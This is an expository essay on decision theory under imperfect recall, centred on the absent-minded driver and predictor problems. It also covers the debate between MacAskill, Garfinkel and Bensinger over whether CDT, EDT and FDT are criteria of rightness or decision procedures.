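Many agents act more than once, and their early acts affect what they see later. Game theorists represent such a problem as a *one-player game in extensive form*, which is a tree of possible histories. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and each path ends in a payoff. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an *information set*. A policy for such a game is called a strategy, and it assigns one act, or one lottery over acts, to each information set.

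An agent has *perfect recall* if it always remembers which information sets it has passed through and what it did there. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) cites the well-known result that, for such an agent, a strategy is best at the outset if and only if it is *time consistent*. A strategy is time consistent if an agent following it never reaches an information set where a different strategy for the rest of the tree would have a higher expected payoff. With perfect recall, the programmer and the agent therefore agree throughout.

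Piccione and Rubinstein extend the result to some forgetful agents. The agent must never meet the same information set twice on one path, and it must always reach a given information set through the same earlier ones, however the chance moves turn out. An agent that forgets its own first move can meet these conditions, but one that learns how a coin landed and then forgets it might not. Like the formula above, the proof splits a strategy's payoff between the paths that pass through a given information set and the paths that avoid it.

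Forgetting in this sense can occur without a failure of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its members share its interests and act on different occasions, each following simple instructions given in advance, and the strategy is the collection of these instructions. A programmer whose code will run in many places is in a similar position if the running copies cannot always determine where they are.

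A predictor fits into such a tree if she forecasts by running a copy of the agent. The copy chooses first, its choice determines what goes into the box, and then the agent chooses. If the agent cannot tell whether it is the copy, both choices belong to one information set, so the strategy must be the same for both.

Demski uses these trees to explain UDT. On his account, a UDT agent follows the best strategy for the whole tree, even if that strategy is not *subgame-optimal*, meaning best in each part of the tree taken alone. CDT requires subgame-optimality, so its followers take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. The word "subgame" is a little loose here, since game theorists do not usually let a subgame contain only part of an information set that the agent shares with a copy.

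Demski adds that these trees cannot represent unfair problems. Payoffs depend only on the sequence of acts and chance moves, so a tree cannot include a predictor who rewards agents for deciding by alphabetical order. The model also excludes other players and uncertainty about logical facts. Demski's claim that UDT is optimal in a straightforward sense applies only within these limits.

cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, had already proposed the same model on LessWrong. Garrabrant objected that the post ignored a detail about what a strategy is. On the interpretation that he tentatively called standard, it is a probability distribution over complete assignments of outputs to information sets. The detail matters if an agent can meet the same information set twice. An agent that draws a complete assignment at the start will do the same thing both times,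 but one that draws afresh at each visit may not.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example depends on this difference. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

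Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that this plan takes him past both junctions, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than 1. But if he exits whenever he reaches a junction, he cannot have passed one already, so he must be at the first, where he ought to continue.

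He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues whenever he reaches a junction. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.

Now suppose he has adopted the best plan and arrives at a junction. Every trip includes the first junction and two-thirds of trips include the second, so he gives 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider *p* for this junction and any later one. If α is his probability of being at the first junction, the new *p* is worth

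α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*).

The best choice is *p* = (7α − 3)/6α. With α = 3/5 this gives 1/3, half the value he planned. By his run-time calculation, the revised rule is worth 1.8 and the original plan 1.6. He has learned nothing surprising, since he was certain to reach a junction, and he wants the same things as before. Battigalli (1997) also stresses that this kind of inconsistency doesn't come from a change in preferences.

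But adopting the revised rule changes the belief it was based on. A driver who continues only a third of the time seldom reaches the second junction, so he should now assign probability 3/4 to being at the first, and the formula then gives *p* = 1/2. The belief and the rule are consistent only at *p* = 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best strategy available there.

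### What the driver controls at a junction

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can choose only what to do at the junction where he is. The same reasoning will apply at the other junction, but he cannot act there now.

Suppose, then, that he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, whatever he does at this one. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3, so continuing there is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

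No other *p* has this property. If he expected to continue more than two-thirds of the time, exiting would look better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would. So *p* = 2/3 is an *equilibrium*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow this policy on all other occasions has no reason to depart from it on one.

The driver values his position at 1.6 at a junction, although the trip was worth only 4/3 at the bar. Grove and Halpern, who also replied to Piccione and Rubinstein, point out that he would therefore refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, even though he thought that price fair before he set out. The value rises because a trip that reaches two junctions counts twice in his beliefs at a junction, and such trips have higher payoffs on average than those that end at the first exit. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, treats this shift as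 a separate matter and maintains that the plan that is best before the trip is still best during it.

Piccione and Rubinstein worked through the same repair in their original article and found it plausible but not compulsory. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they answer Aumann, Hart and Perry's remark that controlling the other junction would take wizardry by asking why a driver would believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

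They also disagree with Battigalli about how far an agent can control its later acts. On his view, an agent that reconsiders its plan controls its present act but cannot instruct its later self to deviate at an information set the plan would have reached anyway. They agree that this fits some teams, but they imagine an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery and can still tell it whether to fire. The tree does not specify which messages can get through.

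Piccione and Rubinstein then give the driver a program to make his choices. After the program produces its lottery, he can type Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some other probability at every junction from then on. Suppose the program follows the best plan and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. If the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier junction, he calculates an expected payoff of 1.8 for N and 1.6 for Y, so he seems to have good reason to reprogram himself.

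A programmer at the bar would not want the driver to type N. A driver who types N whenever he can will type it at the first junction, and a trip on which he continues with probability 1/3 throughout is worth only 1. Such a driver could also work out that he is at the first junction whenever he has the choice, because the replacement program never prompts him. The best probability of continuing there is again 2/3. The case for typing N therefore depends on the driver assuming that he would not have typed it earlier.

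### Why the best plan survives

The agreement between the bar and the junction is an instance of a general result. For the driver, continuing at the present junction is better than exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). The numerator is the slope of the curve 4*p* − 3*p*², which the planner maximizes, and the denominator is the number of junctions the driver can expect to pass through. Continuing is therefore better than exiting exactly when a small increase in *p* would improve the plan. At the best plan no such increase would help, so continuing is no better than exiting.

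Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves this for any problem in which the agent responds only to its current observation and its expected number of actions is finite. Under SIA, the *self-indication assumption*, an agent gives each place it might be in a probability proportional to how often it expects to be there, as the driver does when he arrives at 3/5. Taylor considers shifting a little probability from one act to another after a given observation. To a first approximation, this changes the policy's value by the sum of the gains on each occasion when the agent makes that observation. If CDT with these beliefs favoured a different act, shifting probability towards that act would raise the policy's value, so the policy could not have been the best.

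Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every optimal strategy passes this kind of test. Philosophers call the beliefs involved *thirding*, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. On waking, a thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3, because in the long run one in three wakings follows heads. A halfer gives it 1/2, because Beauty was sure to wake either way.

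Under CDT, the result holds only if the agent is a thirder. A halfer divides each possible trip's probability equally among the junctions on it, so the driver would give 2/3 to being at the first junction. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 by the causal calculation and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan.

Halving is the rule that works with EDT, as Oesterheld, a researcher on decision theory and game theory, shows in a comment on Taylor's post. An EDT driver treats his choice of *p* here as evidence that he uses the same *p* at every junction, and he recalculates his beliefs for each *p* he considers. He divides each trip's probability among its junctions and then adds the shares back up, which gives 4*p* − 3*p*², the planner's formula. Another commenter asked whether the dividing and adding had any significance. Oesterheld answered that it gives EDT the beliefs about location that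 people expect it to have, though he thinks it is "nonsense" from a purely mathematical point of view.

The following table shows what the driver does at a junction if he planned to continue with probability 2/3.

| What he assumes about his choice | Probability of being at the first junction | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| It controls this junction and any later one | 3/5 (thirding) | Continues with probability 1/3 |
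| It controls this junction only | 3/5 (thirding) | Keeps to the plan |
| It controls this junction only | 2/3 (halving) | Continues for certain |
| It is evidence about both junctions | Halving, recalculated for each *p* | Keeps to the plan |

Bets show why the beliefs and the decision theory have to match. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at each waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who judges each bet separately accepts every time. She wins $1.10 after heads but loses $2 over the two wakings after tails, so on average she loses 45 cents per experiment. Piccione and Rubinstein use a case like this to argue against halving. A halfer who follows EDT declines the bet, because she realises that if she accepts once, she accepts at both wakings.

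According to Oesterheld, Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that each of these two pairings recommends the best ex ante policy in some class of cases. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as run-time alternatives to ex ante optimality. Oesterheld warns that his result for EDT can fail when two situations look different to the agent but are otherwise identical, so that its choice in one is evidence about its choice in the other. Vincent Conitzer has constructed a set of bets that exploits such an agent.

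An agent that acts repeatedly can apply EDT in two ways, by conditioning on its next act alone or on its whole policy. Suppose it must open the box before deciding what to take. Opening the box is not evidence about what the agent will do next, but a policy of opening it and then leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the agent will find the million. Once it has seen the million, an agent using either version takes everything, because it has updated on what it saw. CDT has only one natural extension to repeated action, because agents that follow it do not treat their acts as evidence.

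### Equilibria that are not the best plan

Every best policy is an equilibrium, but an agent that reaches an equilibrium may still be following a bad policy. A comment on Demski's post *CDT=EDT=UDT* illustrates this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. His best policy is to continue at every junction and get 2. But if he expects to exit at every junction, he knows he must be at the first, where exiting gets him 1. He would expect to exit at the second junction if he continued, which would get him 0, so he exits as he expected to and gets 1.

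The plan is now worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and it has a third equilibrium at *p* = 1/4, where exiting and continuing are both worth 0.8 to the driver at a junction. Evaluated at the bar, before he sets out, the plan is worth 0.875, the lowest value any *p* can give. A curve's slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a driver who considers only one act at a time cannot tell which he is at.

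Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) give a theorem that makes the relation exact. They study *de se* choice, in which an agent forms beliefs about where it is and judges what a single act there would bring about. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem as covering problems in which the environment depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies. In these problems, a policy is an equilibrium for CDT with thirding if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value at first order. The best policy always meets this condition, but a policy that is only locally best can also meet it, and so can the worst policy.

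An EDT driver avoids this problem because he expects to continue at both junctions if he continues at this one. He can still settle on an inferior policy when the junctions look different. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets what it chose, and then chooses again. Two rights are worth 2, two lefts are worth 1, and one of each is worth 0. An agent that expects to choose left at the other choice will choose left at this one too. Piccione and Rubinstein use a similar example to show that checking one act at a time does not rule out the inferior strategy.

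A programmer has no such difficulty, since he fixes both choices together. Neither does an agent following UDT1.1, because it compares whole policies before it looks at its observation. Demski notes that people sometimes summarize Taylor's result as saying that UDT equals CDT with SIA. He says it is more accurate to call UDT's policies a subset of those that CDT with SIA allows, because a UDT agent can coordinate its choices and an agent using CDT with SIA cannot. Demski's post also equated the original version of UDT with both EDT and CDT. Wei Dai objected and ranked the three by how well their followers coordinate, with UDT first and CDT last, and Demski accepted the correction. Demski no longer endorses the post's general approach, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

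The results also depend on whether the agent can randomise. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that every game with imperfect recall has a CDT equilibrium, but it allows players to randomise. If the original driver cannot, he has no equilibrium, because he prefers to continue when he expects to exit and to exit when he expects to continue. Aumann, Hart and Perry did not consider this version particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest there, because being rational does not guarantee that an agent has a coin to toss.

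### Predictors as copies of the agent

These theorems apply directly to a predictor who runs the agent's program. Suppose she never errs and predicts the agent's choice by showing a copy of it a full box. She fills the real box only if the copy leaves the $1,000. An agent that sees a million may therefore be the copy. If its policy is to leave the $1,000, it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. Taking both boxes would gain the agent $1,000 if it is the original, but would cost the original $999,000 if the agent is the copy. A CDT agent with these beliefs leaves the $1,000, even though it has updated on everything it sees.

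This changes how the problem departs from the simple formula. Oesterheld notes that, in Taylor's setting, the chance of making an observation at least once cannot depend on how the agent responds to it. Here the copy sees a full box whatever the policy, but the policy affects how often the agent sees a full box, and so what the agent should believe about where it is.

The argument also assumes that the copy cares about what the original receives. The tree builds this in by attaching payoffs only to the ends of paths. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that an agent who cared only about itself would reason differently. If it is the simulation, it will stop existing when the simulation ends, so only its choice as the original matters to it.

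Cooper and her co-authors ask whether the method extends to predictors who are imperfect or do not simulate the agent. For a predictor who is 75% accurate, they suggest imagining that she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A thirder facing this predictor assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. By CDT's calculation, one-boxing is then worth about $333,000 more than two-boxing. The ex ante comparison also favors one-boxing, by $750,000 to $251,000.

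They also describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each choice with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

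A vote among simulations can produce this formula, though a coin toss between simulating and guessing cannot. Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT then has three equilibria: defecting for certain, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. Their ex ante values are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, so the third is the best policy and the second is the worst. Certain defection is an equilibrium because a single simulation that cooperated would be outvoted by the other two.

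How far the method extends depends on how smoothly the environment responds to the agent's probabilities. If the response is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, Cooper and colleagues can construct an exact model out of simulations. If the response is continuous, they can approximate it by a series of such models, whose best policies approach the true best policy. If it is differentiable, they can assign suitable beliefs without constructing simulations. They also show that, for some responses with jumps, no reasonable theory of beliefs about location makes CDT always compatible with the best policy. A predictor who reads the agent's code creates a jump if she fills the box only when the probability of one-boxing is at least a half.

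A programmer could use these results to build an agent that follows CDT and still takes one box. But the agent would have to think that it might be part of the predictor's reasoning, even if the predictor only applied a formula. Cooper and colleagues suggest justifying this belief on the grounds that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. People who reject this can accept the theorems and still think the agent's beliefs are false. The standard the agent meets is also evidential, because it conditions on the policy. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, an agent that used CDT to choose a policy at any later time would still choose to take both boxes.

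### Limits on what the agent can know or remember

The theorem about the driver assumes that his uncertainty is symmetrical, so that at either junction he considers both possible. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption. A driver might recognise the first junction, for example, but be unable to tell at the second which one he has reached. Board constructs a case with asymmetrical uncertainty in which the best plan is not an equilibrium at run time. Board also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. A programmer therefore cannot assume that better sensors will bring the agent's choices closer to the best policy.

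*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from a device's behaviour and asks which goals an observer could attribute to it. In its version of the driver's problem, his only aim is to turn off at the second exit. If he has no memory, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one quarter, when he tosses a fair coin at each exit. If the programmer may choose any device, a randomising device is never the only optimal one for a goal. Among devices without memory, however, the coin-tosser is optimal for the driver's problem, so an observer could explain its behaviour by attributing that problem to it. Whether an agent's acts look like the best policy thus depends on which policies its programmer could choose from.

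## Is a standard for right acts a rival to a procedure for agents?

An agent that can see a million dollars in box B loses $1,000 by following the best policy. Many philosophers think one can consistently call the policy best and the act irrational, because how an engineer should build an agent is a different question from whether the agent's act is rational. They take this distinction from ethics, where utilitarians needed it to answer an old objection.

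### The distinction in ethics

Act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Critics objected that nobody could live by it, since people who worked out the effects of every act would never get anything done. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales replied that the critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them. Philosophers now call the first a *criterion of rightness* and the second a *decision procedure*.

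In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game. A person who had never heard of utilitarianism could also always act rightly by the utilitarian criterion. Some people would do less good after learning that utilitarianism was true, perhaps because others would see them as manipulative.

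In a well-known example that Peter Railton gave in 1984, Juan lives apart from his wife, Linda, and makes an extra trip to see her when she is unhappy. If the fare would have done more good given to charity, the trip is wrong by the utilitarian criterion. But a man as devoted as Juan will make the trip, and he may do more good over his life than a less devoted man would. A utilitarian can therefore approve of Juan's character and still think he acted wrongly.

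In *Reasons and Persons*, also from 1984, Derek Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, anyone who accepts it ought to make himself believe a different one. He argued that such a theory could still be true.

In Juan's case, we can evaluate both an act and a character. The kinds of thing a theory evaluates are called its *evaluative focal points*, and they can also include rules, motives and beliefs. A theory is direct about acts if it judges them by their own consequences, and indirect if it judges them by their relation to something else. For example, Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism ranks sets of rules by their consequences and counts an act as right if it conforms to the best set, so it is direct about rules and indirect about acts. Around 2000, Shelly Kagan, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith developed *global consequentialism*, which instead judges everything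 directly by its consequences.

### Two meanings of "CDT"

MacAskill uses these distinctions to criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper. He cannot tell whether they mean FDT to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures. He finds that they most often ask which decision theory would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime if the agent ran it. He takes this to be a search for the best decision procedure. But philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, which assess acts directly. He concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and he finds it odd to compare them as rivals.

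Later in 2019, Garfinkel introduced a notation for this distinction in an online exchange with Bensinger and others. R_CDT is a criterion of rightness on which a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the decision procedure of making only decisions that are rational under R_CDT. Only R_CDT is a claim that can be true or false, since P_CDT is a process that a person can follow or a machine can run.

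Garfinkel thinks philosophers usually mean R_CDT when they talk about CDT, while people in AI safety usually mean P_CDT. He compares talk of an agent "using" R_CDT to talk of "using" deontology, a family of duty-based ethical theories. He thinks R_CDT may be true and that building an agent that follows P_CDT may also be a mistake.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts this more bluntly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026): "Decision theories are theories of rationality, not of how to program an AI." The essay distinguishes dispositions that are beneficial to have from dispositions that are rational. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay him $100. Critics of FDT can accept that it is better to be someone who would refuse. But once the blackmailer has made his demand, paying costs $100 and refusing ruins the victim's life, so on this view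 the rational act is to pay. Defenders of FDT deny that beneficial and rational dispositions can differ in this way, and Bentham's Bulldog says they need to argue for this.

One reader complained that the blogger was winning by definition. Philosophers can reserve the term "decision theory" for the study of rational acts, and people who only want to program a machine can call their work something else. But that definition does not settle which acts are rational. It does not exclude the view that refusing the blackmailer is rational, because that is a view about an act.

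### Choosing a procedure takes a criterion

MacAskill doubts that FDT would win even as an account of the best procedure, partly because no real agent could run any of these theories all the time. His own brain could not do the calculations, so he almost always relies on rules of thumb. Even when he works out an expected value, he does not consider every possible act and state of the world, which would take years. He expects the answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the machine's computing power.

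MacAskill also argues that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory a parent should want a daughter to follow. MacAskill says he would hope that she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and CDT if he knew that she didn't have the gene. One commenter found the first hope baffling, since the daughter either has the gene or doesn't, and the theory she adopts afterwards cannot change that.

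The commenter is right if one judges the daughter's procedure by its effects, but MacAskill's hope makes sense if one judges it as evidence. In a case like the smoking lesion, learning that she will follow EDT, and so refrain from smoking, could be good news about her genes. The commenter and MacAskill are therefore ranking procedures by different criteria. A programmer has the same difficulty when a predictor has already forecast what he will write, since he must decide whether to treat his choice as evidence about the forecast. A criterion differs from a procedure, but the programmer needs a criterion to say which procedure is best, so he cannot entirely avoid the philosopher's question.

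Garfinkel noticed that the best procedure to install in others can differ from the best one to adopt oneself. If R_CDT is true, an engineer who builds twin AI systems for a prisoner's dilemma should make them cooperate, since her choice affects both. But R_CDT also implies that a twin that already exists and is choosing its own procedure should commit to defecting, because its commitment has no effect on the other twin.

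### Global CDT

MacAskill's alternative applies one standard to everything one can evaluate. He defines *global expected utility theory* as the view that the right thing of any kind is the one that maximises expected utility. He favours *global CDT*, the version that calculates expected utility causally.

MacAskill says that in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. A cooperative character can have good effects if the person will play again, if her past cooperation brings her new opportunities, or if other people can tell what she is like. He says similar things about blackmail. Some philosophers describe such cases as "rational irrationality", but he thinks this is inaccurate because no single thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, an irrational act comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

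Global CDT gives several verdicts on the transparent Newcomb problem, depending on what one evaluates.

| What one evaluates | What it can affect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act on seeing the million | Whether the agent gets the extra $1,000 | Take both boxes |
| A program installed before the forecast | The forecast, and so the contents of box B | Leave the $1,000 |
| A program installed after the forecast | Whether the agent gets the extra $1,000 | Take both boxes |
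| The output of the agent's decision function | The agent's act, and the forecast if the predictor computes the same function | Leave the $1,000 |

Global CDT reaches the same verdicts on programs as a programmer who follows ordinary CDT. It therefore favours a cooperative disposition only where that disposition has good effects, as MacAskill's conditions imply. It gives no reason to adopt one for a single game against a twin copied earlier.

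The last row comes from Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay. He was puzzled that MacAskill could accept global CDT and still find no sense in which FDT does best. He suggests understanding FDT as evaluating "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". Changing that output would also change the behaviour of a predictor who runs the same algorithm, and to that extent even global CDT would endorse FDT's choice. This focal point also avoids the worry about computing power, because it concerns the best response to one situation rather than the best general method for a limited brain.

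MacAskill doubts that such a focal point is well defined, because he thinks there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two calculators compute the same thing depends on what the sign means in that country, which nothing inside the machines settles. If it means "negative" there too, they compute different things, but if the convention is reversed, they compute the same thing in different notation.

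Another commenter replied that the calculators are the same up to relabelling, and that one can choose whichever interpretation matters for the problem. Demski concedes that this is a big challenge for FDT, but he thinks he needs facts about computation anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on which computations occur in it.

A causal decision theorist could also reject the last row because what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, and nobody can intervene on a mathematical fact as one can on an event. Adopting global CDT therefore doesn't settle the original dispute, since people who disagreed about whether to leave the $1,000 can now disagree about whether it is proper to evaluate a function's output by its effects.

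### Bensinger's case for one question

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied to Garfinkel that good decisions in an AI and in a brain are not separate subjects. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they reach their answers by different methods, and people switch freely between doing a sum in their heads and doing it on a machine. Bensinger thinks decisions are similar. A human who builds an AI, an AI that builds another AI, and an agent that improves its own reasoning are all delegating choices to a later reasoner. The practical details differ, but he sees no reason for the underlying rules of decision to differ.

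Garfinkel agreed with Bensinger about brains and machines. R_CDT applies to the acts of both, and either could follow P_CDT. In Garfinkel's example of the twins, the engineer and the twin should choose different procedures because their choices have different effects, and this would be equally true if the twins were human. Under R_CDT, Bensinger's comparison between delegating to a machine and delegating to one's later self therefore holds only when the two choices have the same effects.

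Bensinger next addressed the distinction itself, saying that he and his colleagues care mainly about the criterion of rightness. He said this is partly why the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic", because what matters is an agent's outputs, not the steps that produce them. An agent that follows FDT can cooperate with another agent whose choices match FDT's recommendations, whatever computation produces those choices.

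Bensinger added that researchers at MIRI write down algorithms because this has helped clarify what a criterion implies. He noted that academic philosophers do this too, citing the step-by-step procedures that James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed for *Death in Damascus*, a problem in which choosing either option is evidence that the other would have been better. He also said that MIRI studied decision theory to understand how decision-making works, not to pick a theory to install in an AI, and he took the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT as a sign that something basic was missing.

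MacAskill's reading still fits many sentences in the 2017 paper, which often compares what different kinds of agents earn. Bensinger admitted that the paper poorly explained how it relates to the philosophical literature. But if he describes the project correctly, its supporters also want to say which acts are rational, so they do compete with causal decision theorists on that question.

### A rival criterion

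Garfinkel formulated a criterion, R_UDT, under which an act is rational only if the best lifelong decision procedure would have chosen it. The best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently. R_UDT refers to a procedure, but it is a standard for acts. When an agent in Newcomb's problem can see the million, taking both boxes is rational under R_CDT and irrational under R_UDT. Both verdicts concern the same act at the same moment, by an agent with the same goals and information, so they cannot both be correct.

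MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares provide an indirect account of the rightness of acts, but an indirect theory can still contradict a direct one. Moral philosophers treat Hooker's rule-consequentialism as a rival to act utilitarianism because the two disagree about whether to follow the best rules when breaking them would do more good. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart dismissed following a rule in such a case as "rule worship". A follower of CDT can make the same complaint about an agent that leaves behind $1,000 that it can see, but he then accepts that he and his opponent disagree about what the agent should do.

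Garfinkel said that R_UDT would depart significantly from mainstream academic opinion, and that academic decision theorists should care a lot about whether it is true. He was less sure that the question mattered in practice, because he expected the two criteria to favour similar designs for AI systems.

MacAskill's charge therefore works against an argument that goes directly from the claim that a programmer should install FDT to the conclusion that each act FDT recommends is rational. That argument is missing a step, which R_UDT would supply. One can turn any procedure into a criterion by calling an act rational whenever the procedure would choose it. So classifying FDT as a procedure cannot show that it has no corresponding criterion, though anyone who proposes that criterion has to defend it.

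R_UDT, as Garfinkel states it, is hard to defend in detail. Suppose the best method available to a chess player with a human brain makes her lose her queen in one rare position. Under R_UDT, losing the queen there is rational, even if she could easily have seen the danger. If an agent will meet a predictor who richly rewards the habit of choosing by alphabetical order, it is rational under R_UDT for the agent to choose alphabetically everywhere. The agent's rational choice in the ordinary Newcomb problem could also depend on whether it will later or earlier meet the demon in Newcomb's Revenge.

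A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggested a narrower criterion, under which the right act in a problem is the one an agent would perform if someone had built it for that problem as CDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, building a one-boxer causes both the agent and the predictor's simulation of it to take one box. CDT therefore recommends building a one-boxer, and taking one box is the right act by this criterion. In MacAskill's sandwich example, nobody predicts what the woman will choose, so a builder would want her to use what she has learned about her tastes.

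This version uses only causal effects and considers one problem at a time, but it requires an imaginary builder who works before the predictor makes her forecast. If he started afterwards, CDT would have him build a two-boxer, and taking both boxes would become the right act. The commenter acknowledges that the criterion needs some account of "what you knew at the time". A critic can fairly ask why an agent that nobody built should care what an imaginary builder would have wanted.

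Demski answers that evaluations at different levels ought to fit together, so that the best decision procedures follow the best policies and the best policies take the best acts. He regards MacAskill's distinctions as an attempt to avoid this argument, and says that they only make it clearer. CDT and EDT fail this standard of fit because their followers would choose to replace them. Demski does not claim that only FDT could meet it, and he is not certain that FDT does.

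One could also make the levels agree by starting from acts. If the best policy were made up of the acts that look best at the time, the best policy in the transparent Newcomb problem would be to take both boxes. A programmer who writes the code before the forecast would not want that policy. Anyone who insists that the levels agree therefore has good reason to start from the policy, as UDT does. But the levels then agree by definition, since an act counts as best because it belongs to the best policy. Followers of CDT would rather let the levels disagree than give up judging acts by their own effects.

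### Is it a dispute about the word "right"?

Garfinkel set out the argument against R_CDT to show where it depends on the levels agreeing:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who follow P_CDT earn less expected utility than agents who follow certain other procedures.
2. Agents should follow whichever procedure earns them the most.
3. So agents should not follow P_CDT.
4. If agents should not follow a procedure, the matching criterion is false.
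5. So R_CDT is false.

Garfinkel calls the fourth step "No Self-Effacement". He uses "self-effacing" more loosely than Parfit, since a person can give up P_CDT and still believe R_CDT. Bensinger doubts that this is easy for people. He thinks those who praise CDT or identify with it will find it harder to stop following it when they should. If he is right, R_CDT could become self-effacing in Parfit's stricter sense. But Bensinger does not treat this as a reason to deny R_CDT if it is true, because he thinks people should accept inconvenient truths.

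Garfinkel rejects the fourth step because it conflicts with his principle that it is irrational to do what will definitely make things worse. It can be rational to commit to a procedure that later requires leaving the $1,000, and under No Self-Effacement, leaving it would also have to be rational. Garfinkel sees nothing odd about rationally committing to act irrationally in the future.

Another participant in the exchange questioned whether the intuition behind Garfinkel's principle applies only to single acts. It sounds almost as plausible that a rational *person* would not do what definitely makes things worse, or that doing so is bad *policy*. People find these versions appealing until they consider cases with predictors, where a good policy sometimes includes such acts. If the original intuition covered acts, people and policies, it supports R_CDT less strongly than Garfinkel supposes.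 Garfinkel replied that his intuition is specifically about acts.

Bensinger asked what would make such a principle correct. It might help people get other things they want, but he thinks UDT is more useful for that. Or people might value feeling causally effective, though he doubts that this could outweigh everything else they care about. Garfinkel instead uses "rational" for a basic notion of what a person should do, which he thinks nobody can define in terms of what people want. He also allowed that there might be no such thing, in which case no criterion would be correct. Engineers would then have even less reason to read academic decision theory, since its main question would have no answer. Bensinger disagreed about the literature's value, pointing out that much of the ancient Greeks' astronomy was useful even though many of them thought the planets were intelligent beings.

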